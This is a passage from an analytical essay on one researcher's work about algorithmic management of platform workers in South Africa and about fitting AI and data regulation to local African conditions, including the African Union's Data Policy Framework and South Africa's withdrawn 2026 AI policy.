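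These are the recollections of 59 workers who were acquaintances, so they cannot be used to estimate an average wage or to separate the effect of too many drivers from that of price wars or higher fuel prices. But they show how a cut in earnings happened and what it meant to the people affected, which a survey question about monthly income would miss.

Platform workers also described dangers in their work. Uber and Bolt drivers had a panic button, but it was on the phone, which robbers usually took first. Delivery drivers said they had to report a crash quickly so that a colleague could collect the food. Some had spent long periods in hospital without income or a follow-up call. Domestic workers could leave a threatening client, but some stayed because they needed the money.

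Participants in all the groups described close surveillance. A Mr D driver said the company would ask why he was in one part of Cape Town when he was supposed to be in another, even between jobs. Workers could not challenge their ratings or take their records to another platform, so anyone who switched lost the reputation they had built.

### How algorithmic management makes insecure work worse

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign and price work and to monitor and discipline workers. On these platforms, the app records each worker's location, cancellations and customer ratings, which the software uses to allocate the next job. Because the workers are contractors who earn only when they work, the platform can cut their income without dismissing or even telling them.

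Domestic workers told Ahmed and colleagues that one low rating could downgrade them, and that they then needed ten five-star ratings in a row to recover. This can be very slow, even for a good worker. If she gets five stars on 90% of jobs, and each rating is independent of the others, she has a 35% chance of recovering in her next ten jobs and would need about 19 jobs on average. At 80%, she would need about 42. The system offers her less work until she recovers.

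So workers had strong reasons to avoid complaints. Domestic workers went in sick or washed clothes by hand, which the platform did not allow, because clients might punish them for refusing. Drivers could decline trips to dangerous areas, but too many cancellations could get them blocked.

Domestic workers described area managers who gave good shifts to favourites or in return for bribes, and participants saw automatic allocation as an improvement. Ahmed and her co-authors did not inspect any platform's software, so the accounts of how it makes decisions are partly the workers' inferences.

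### Women's and men's pay

The focus groups followed an earlier analysis of After Access survey data, which found that men earned more than women who did the same type of platform work and had the same digital skills. Ahmed and colleagues give no figure for the gap. Part of it remained after the analysis controlled for measured differences between workers, and the focus groups were meant to find out why. The cause could be discrimination or other factors the survey did not capture.

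The research was poorly designed to explain differences between women's and men's experiences of platform work. All the drivers were men, so the explanations for why few women drive, mainly danger, long hours and childcare, came from people who had not faced those barriers as women. To explain unequal pay for the same work, the researchers would have needed to study women and men doing the same work. They also report that domestic workers seemed to face stricter discipline than drivers, but this comparison is as much between occupations as between women and men.

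A later survey covered workers on 18 platforms in five African countries. *Gendered inequalities of platform work in Africa* reports that many basic conditions, including contracts, social protection and algorithmic management, did not differ by gender. However, the survey did not cover domestic work, so women may still be worse off because of the jobs that platforms offer them.

### What the researchers asked for, and the law since

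Ahmed and colleagues wanted platforms to meet national labour standards, explain their algorithms and accept assessment by outsiders such as Fairwork, an Oxford-based project that scores platforms on pay, contracts and management. They asked regulators to collect better evidence, write standards for algorithmic transparency and run campaigns to teach consumers what workers are entitled to. They wanted unions to support all this but gave them no distinct task. Organising would be hard in any case. Cape Town drivers said they seldom went on strike because most of them were foreigners.

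Some of the proposals are weaker than others. Access to source code may help an auditor find discrimination, but a driver whose account has been blocked would be helped more by knowing the reason and having a chance to appeal. The paper also suggests tax discounts for platforms that treat workers well, but Ahmed and Gillwald's own work on tax implies that a discount is worth little to a company that pays hardly any tax in the country.

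A company's legal location has also obstructed labour claims. In January 2018 South Africa's Labour Court overturned a ruling that Uber drivers were employees, because the drivers had brought their case against Uber's local subsidiary but their contracts were with a Dutch company. The court did not decide whether they were employees of the Dutch company.

Transport law has moved further. Regulations from September 2025 require ride-hailing drivers to have operating licences and marked vehicles with panic buttons for passengers. The rules officially recognise drivers who complained in 2021 of waiting years for permits, but they do not make drivers employees or regulate their ratings.

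Workers' complaints have changed little. The University of the Western Cape's *New report exposes exploitative conditions of app-based transport workers in sub-Saharan Africa* reports testimony from six countries, including South Africa, that again describes unfair pay and a lack of labour protection. Worker and union representatives at a 2024 Fairwork workshop in Nairobi also reported unfair conditions. Like the focus groups, these accounts come from people with reason to complain, so they are better evidence that the problems persist than of how many workers face them.

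## Data governance and regulation fitted to local conditions

Ahmed's advice on finance, tax and platform work assumes that African governments can't simply copy the rules of richer countries. She favours context-specific regulation, or rules designed around a country's own institutions, markets and inequalities. No single paper of hers contains the whole argument, so the steps below are a reconstruction from the 2021 fintech study, the policy brief *Why the G20 Should Lead Multilateral Reform for Inclusive Responsible AI Governance* (Ahmed, Tobing and Soliman, 2023) and the essay *The white saviour industrial complex and global AI governance* (Ahmed, 2024).

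1. AI carries the assumptions of the people and places that build it.
2. African economies differ from those places and from one another.
3. Rules from those places assume infrastructure, data and regulators that African countries may lack.
4. African governments should therefore fit their rules to local conditions, and coordinate them across departments, because one AI system can come under several.

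The claim about AI's assumptions is well supported, at least for systems trained on unrepresentative data, but it does not by itself establish the conclusion about law. A government could adopt a foreign law unchanged and still require developers to test their systems on local people.

Ahmed has good figures on the differences between African economies. They are percentages of people in each country, taken from a chart in the fintech study.

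| | South Africa | Nigeria | Kenya | Ghana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected to the main electricity grid | 89 | 66 | 42 | 85 |
| National identity document | 92 | 38 | 91 | no figure |
| Account at a financial institution | 67 | 39 | 56 | 42 |
| Mobile money account | 19 | 6 | 73 | 39 |

Her main example is M-Pesa, which succeeded in Kenya but, she writes, "failed to launch" in South Africa and Nigeria. Vodacom did launch it in South Africa in 2010, but closed it six years later. Ahmed's explanation is that fintech products usually fill a gap in a particular market, and the gap was smaller in South Africa, where two thirds of people had an account at a financial institution. That doesn't explain the failure in Nigeria, where most people had no account. Nigeria's central bank kept mobile operators from running mobile money services themselves, so regulation was one of the local conditions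 that affected the outcome.

The claim about imported rules matters most to the argument and has the least evidence. The fintech study lists shortages in the four countries, including computing infrastructure, digitised data, skills and guidance on firms' legal obligations. In the essay, Ahmed says that the European Union's AI rules "may not be suitable" elsewhere and that Western privacy laws may not match other cultures' attitudes to privacy. She doesn't identify a provision that failed after an African country copied it.

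Her figures show how a borrowed rule could fail. If lenders had to check a national identity document before opening an account, the rule would shut out 8% of South Africans and 62% of Nigerians. Other rules should transfer more easily, such as a duty to tell rejected borrowers the reason, which doesn't depend on a national identity system or a reliable power grid. So the argument supports checking each borrowed rule against local conditions, but not a general presumption against borrowing.

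The case for coordination between regulators is easier to make. One of Ahmed's interviewees wanted a "coherent approach" that would let different regulators support fintech without compromising their own mandates. Without coordination, a data regulator could tell a lender to delete its records of borrowers' sex while a financial regulator told it to prove that it treats women fairly, and the lender couldn't easily do both.

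### The law in 2021 and since

All four countries in the fintech study had data protection rules, which also applied to personal data in AI systems. None had regulations specifically for fintech businesses, and financial regulators applied their existing rules. Ahmed thought these might be inadequate because they were written with more traditional products in mind.

| | South Africa | Nigeria | Kenya | Ghana |
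|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | Act, 2013 | Regulation, 2020 | Act, 2019 | Act, 2012 |
| Official fintech initiative | Intergovernmental working group, 2017 | Sandbox framework, 2021 | No information | Central bank fintech unit, 2020 |

A regulatory sandbox lets a firm test a product under a regulator's supervision, usually with a limited number of customers and some rules relaxed. Each of the four central banks had either started a sandbox or announced that it would support fintech incubators, so the study doesn't show that all four had working sandboxes. The dates when the data laws were enacted also don't show whether countries enforced them, and Mudongo found that Kenya was not yet doing so.

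According to Ahmed, none of the four countries had a national AI strategy. South Africa had a presidential commission on the "fourth industrial revolution", and Nigeria had an agency for research in robotics and AI.

Kenya has since adopted an AI strategy for 2025 to 2030. The strategy is unusual in having a budget, according to *Rethinking Africa's Approach to the Politics of AI Governance and Regulation* by CIPESA, an African digital rights organisation. Ghana drafted a strategy for 2023 to 2033. Kenya also began licensing digital lenders in 2022, which partly fills the gap in fintech regulation.

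Nigeria passed a full data protection act in 2023, and the OECD dates Nigeria's AI strategy to 2025. A bill to give the country's information technology agency powers over AI missed the legislature's March 2026 deadline, according to a newsletter by 1906reblabs (2026).

South Africa published an AI policy framework in 2024 but still has no final policy. It withdrew its draft of 10 April 2026 after just over two weeks (Whitehead, 2026, *South Africa's AI policy reset is a chance to build the rules*). News24 had found that some of the academic journals the draft cited did not exist. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, said the most likely explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them (Reuters, 2026, *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources*). A government notice of 12 June made the withdrawal formal, ITWeb reported.

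South Africa's draft national AI policy had proposed several new watchdogs, including a dedicated AI commission. By July the government planned instead to issue guidelines and let each sector write its own AI strategy (van Rooyen, 2026, *Radical rethink for South Africa's national AI policy*). The new draft should reach cabinet by March 2027 and open for public comment only after that (van Rooyen, 2026, *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*).

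Separate strategies for each sector fit part of Ahmed's argument, because banks and hospitals face different risks and their regulators know them better than a new commission would. But she also wants departments to coordinate, which is harder when each sector writes its own plan. Much will depend on whether the guidelines specify who decides when two regulators disagree.

### The African Union's framework

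The African Union has tried to combine common rules with local ones in its Data Policy Framework, which its Executive Council endorsed in February 2022. The African Union counted 32 of its 55 member states with some form of personal data protection. Even in those countries, up to five branches of law dealt with data, including competition and intellectual property, and they sometimes conflicted. The framework covers public, industrial and other non-personal data as well as personal data. Among other things, it recommends that governments:

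- pass data protection laws and give independent authorities the money to enforce them
- set out how competition, data and sector regulators share jurisdiction
- publish more government data in standard formats that African researchers and firms can use
- let people move their data from one provider to another
- allow data to cross borders, subject to safeguards for rights and security
- ratify the African Union's convention on cybersecurity and personal data

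The framework includes gig workers among the groups expected to benefit from a right to move their data. That right could help the drivers and cleaners in Ahmed's focus groups who lost their ratings when they changed platforms, but only if it covers ratings and the new platform accepts them.

The African Union Commission commissioned RIA in 2021 to support work on its data policy framework, with money from the German development agency GIZ. RIA helped a task team draft the framework and then worked on a plan for carrying it out, according to Research ICT Africa's *African Union Data Policy Framework*.

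Ahmed's own part is harder to establish. The acknowledgements thank the institute but none of its researchers by name. Her biography on the International Telecommunication Union's conference page *Advancing Quantum Safe Transitions* (2026) calls her "a key co-author". One recommendation in the text lists "efficient broadband network coverage, reliable energy supply" and foundational digital infrastructure (digital identity, trustworthy payments and data sharing). The introduction to Ahmed's fintech study, which she presented eight months before the endorsement, has nearly the same list in the same order. A colleague could have reused her wording, but the overlap makes it likely that the text at least drew on her work.

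The framework leaves it to national governments to put its principles into law in ways "appropriate to their conditions". Countries can take expensive steps, such as building data infrastructure, at their own pace. Other steps, including making regulators independent and ratifying the convention, do not depend on a country's wealth. The African Union would develop common categories of data and a mechanism for sending data across borders. Kenya and The Gambia could then have different regulators and timetables but agree on what counts as sensitive health data and when it may leave the country.

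CIPESA's *Five Takeaways From the 2022 African Union Data Policy Framework Brief* points out that the framework does not bind member states. A government can cite local conditions to justify either adapting a recommendation or ignoring it. National work has continued, and in February 2026 Research ICT Africa published a news item on The Gambia's data policy titled "Built with Gambians, for Gambians". The African Union also adopted a separate continental AI strategy in July 2024.

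### The cost of different rules

If every country fits its rules to its own conditions, a firm that works in several countries has to follow several sets of rules. If complying with each country's data law cost $40,000 in legal work, a lending start-up that earns $1 million a year across five countries would spend a fifth of its revenue on compliance, while a multinational that earns $1 billion in the same countries would spend 0.02%. Local rules could therefore protect large foreign companies from the African competitors that Ahmed wants to encourage.

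Meta's Kojo Boakye also described the difficulty of working under different African data laws and called for harmonisation through the African Union's framework, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #56 Shaping Africas Digital Future a Forum on Data Governance*. Meta has an interest in lighter rules, and Boakye warned against over-regulation as well. But RIA's Pria Chetty, who has no such interest, told the same forum that fragmented legislation was a problem.

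The African Union lists rules that keep data inside a country among the continent's weaknesses because they limit the data flows that a single digital market needs. Speakers in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #14 Data Without Borders* (2024) wanted governments to sort data into categories so that they could keep some types in the country and share others.

Ahmed and colleagues accept that fragmentation does harm. They propose common standards for combining and sharing data, and say governments need to identify where they can agree on norms and where differences are acceptable or even desirable. This is a good reply in principle, because separate agreements between every pair of 55 countries would number 1,485, whereas a common standard requires each country to adapt its law once. But they don't say which rules belong in which group. Definitions, data formats and conditions for transfers seem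 the best candidates for common rules, because differences there cost firms money without protecting anyone better. Rules on identity checks have more reason to vary, given the figures for Nigeria and South Africa.

### Weak regulators and small markets

Writing original rules takes more expertise than copying them, and enforcing them takes money. CIPESA finds that many African data protection authorities lack a clear source of funding and operate under political appointees, which limits their independence. South Africa has more administrative capacity than most of the continent, but Semafor's *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources* (2026) reports that fictitious citations in the country's draft AI policy raised doubts about the state's ability to regulate AI at all.

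Ahmed recognised the problem in 2021, when the fintech study said governments would need their own AI specialists. One interviewee expected new talent to prefer private companies and could only hope that successful people would later "be altruistic" and help the state. Her 2023 brief calls on the G20 group of large economies to pay for training and technical help. Regulators still have to decide what to do until they have that expertise.

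RIA's implementation plan for the African Union was more practical because it was to include a tool for assessing a country's capacity. A government could use such a tool to choose rules its regulator can enforce. An authority with ten inspectors, for example, might check the largest lenders each year instead of demanding detailed reports from every firm. On this view, weak capacity is one of the local conditions that rules should fit, and it counts against complex imported laws at least as much as against original ones. Regulators can also learn from one another, as GIZ arranged for African data regulators to do in June 2026, according to its *From Policy to Practice*.

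A small country also has little power over a foreign developer, which may leave the market rather than change its model. The African Union describes African states as largely "standard takers" in global negotiations. Ahmed and her co-authors attribute this to the dominance of an "AI Big Three" (China, the European Union and the United States), where the 200 most influential digital technology companies have their headquarters.

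The brief recommends that countries bargain together through a G20 committee on AI and data, with a working group for poorer countries and seats for regional bodies such as the African Union. The G20 made the African Union a permanent member three months later. That gives African governments a voice, but according to the brief's table of institutions, the G20 has limited ability to enforce policies even on its members.

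Governments may have some power over foreign AI models through the local firms that use them. Ghana's central bank can require any lender it licenses to test a model for bias before using it, even though Ghana can't tell the American company that built the model how to train it. The lender then has a reason to demand information from the developer. This works less well for a chatbot that people use directly, because there may be no local firm to license.

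### Who decides what is local

Before rules can be fitted to local conditions, someone has to describe those conditions. In her 2024 essay, Ahmed argues that members of privileged minorities in South Africa have set themselves up as "voices of African people", with generous funding and the support of Western institutions. She thinks they have little reason to change a system that benefits them. She wants marginalised communities to have more representation, local experts to receive funding, and researchers to examine how their own position affects their work.

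The essay doesn't name any such spokespeople and gives no figures on who gets funding or speaks at international meetings, so readers can't judge how common the problem is. Her general point is still sound, because a country's officials, companies and poorest residents may disagree about what local conditions require, and the best-funded group can easily pass off its interests as everyone's.

Governments can also misuse the argument. Ahmed calls the imposition of a single ethical outlook "ethical imperialism", and a repressive government could make the same charge against outsiders who object to its surveillance. She had criticised social media taxes as a form of censorship, so she doesn't accept every local rule. The African Union's framework addresses the problem by making human rights part of the common principles, and Ahmed has since made human rights the basis of her work on quantum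 technology. Her position is most defensible if countries can adapt how they protect rights but must still protect them.

### Ahmed's views since 2021

Ahmed spoke at a New York policy forum in September 2024 and gave an interview, *Shaping the Future of AI Policy*, to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and research groups. In the interview, she called the idea that AI is neutral a major misconception and said that AI can amplify existing inequalities within and between countries. She took the same position in 2021.

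Her account of the causes had changed more. In the fintech study, the obstacles to beneficial AI were mostly within African countries: weak infrastructure, too little digitised data, poor skills and unequal access. In 2024 she said the most significant barriers came from international institutions and value chains rooted in the extraction of labour and natural resources. She wanted to reform the forums where governments negotiate so that poorer countries have an equal voice.

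Ahmed also began calling for aid reform. She said that donor-driven programmes foster dependency, perpetuate tied aid (money the recipient must spend on the donor country's goods or services) and create oligopolies. She wanted long-term investment in infrastructure, education and governance, which donors would plan with local people.

She gave no figures or cases for any of this, as is normal in a short interview, but research on biased systems supports her claim about neutrality. Africa's small part in the global tax talks is one example of unequal institutions, although it doesn't show that such institutions matter more than electricity or schooling. The evidence on aid is mixed. Canadian money paid for RIA's AI4D mapping and German money for its work on the African Union's framework, and African researchers did much of the thinking in both cases. Those projects may be exceptions, but they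 suggest that aid need not create dependency if local researchers set the questions.

Since then Ahmed has worked mainly on quantum technologies, which use the physics of very small particles for computing and communication. She was lead author of a UNESCO issue brief on the subject, published in April 2025, which she presented that July. She warned of a "quantum divide" on top of the digital one and said that 79% of quantum companies had no women among their senior leaders, according to Digital Watch's *Human Rights-Centered Global Governance of Quantum Technologies* (2025).

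She has also returned to the idea of an ecosystem, which she used to study fintech. *An Innovation Ecosystem Ethics Approach for Quantum Safe Transitions* (Ahmed, Bell and Sipinen, 2026) applies it to replacing encryption that future quantum computers could break. Ahmed and her co-authors argue that this change, which engineers usually treat as a technical upgrade, also affects who bears the risks and whom people have to trust. At a session she moderated in July 2026, the organisers warned that choices about standards and procurement could leave some countries newly dependent on others.
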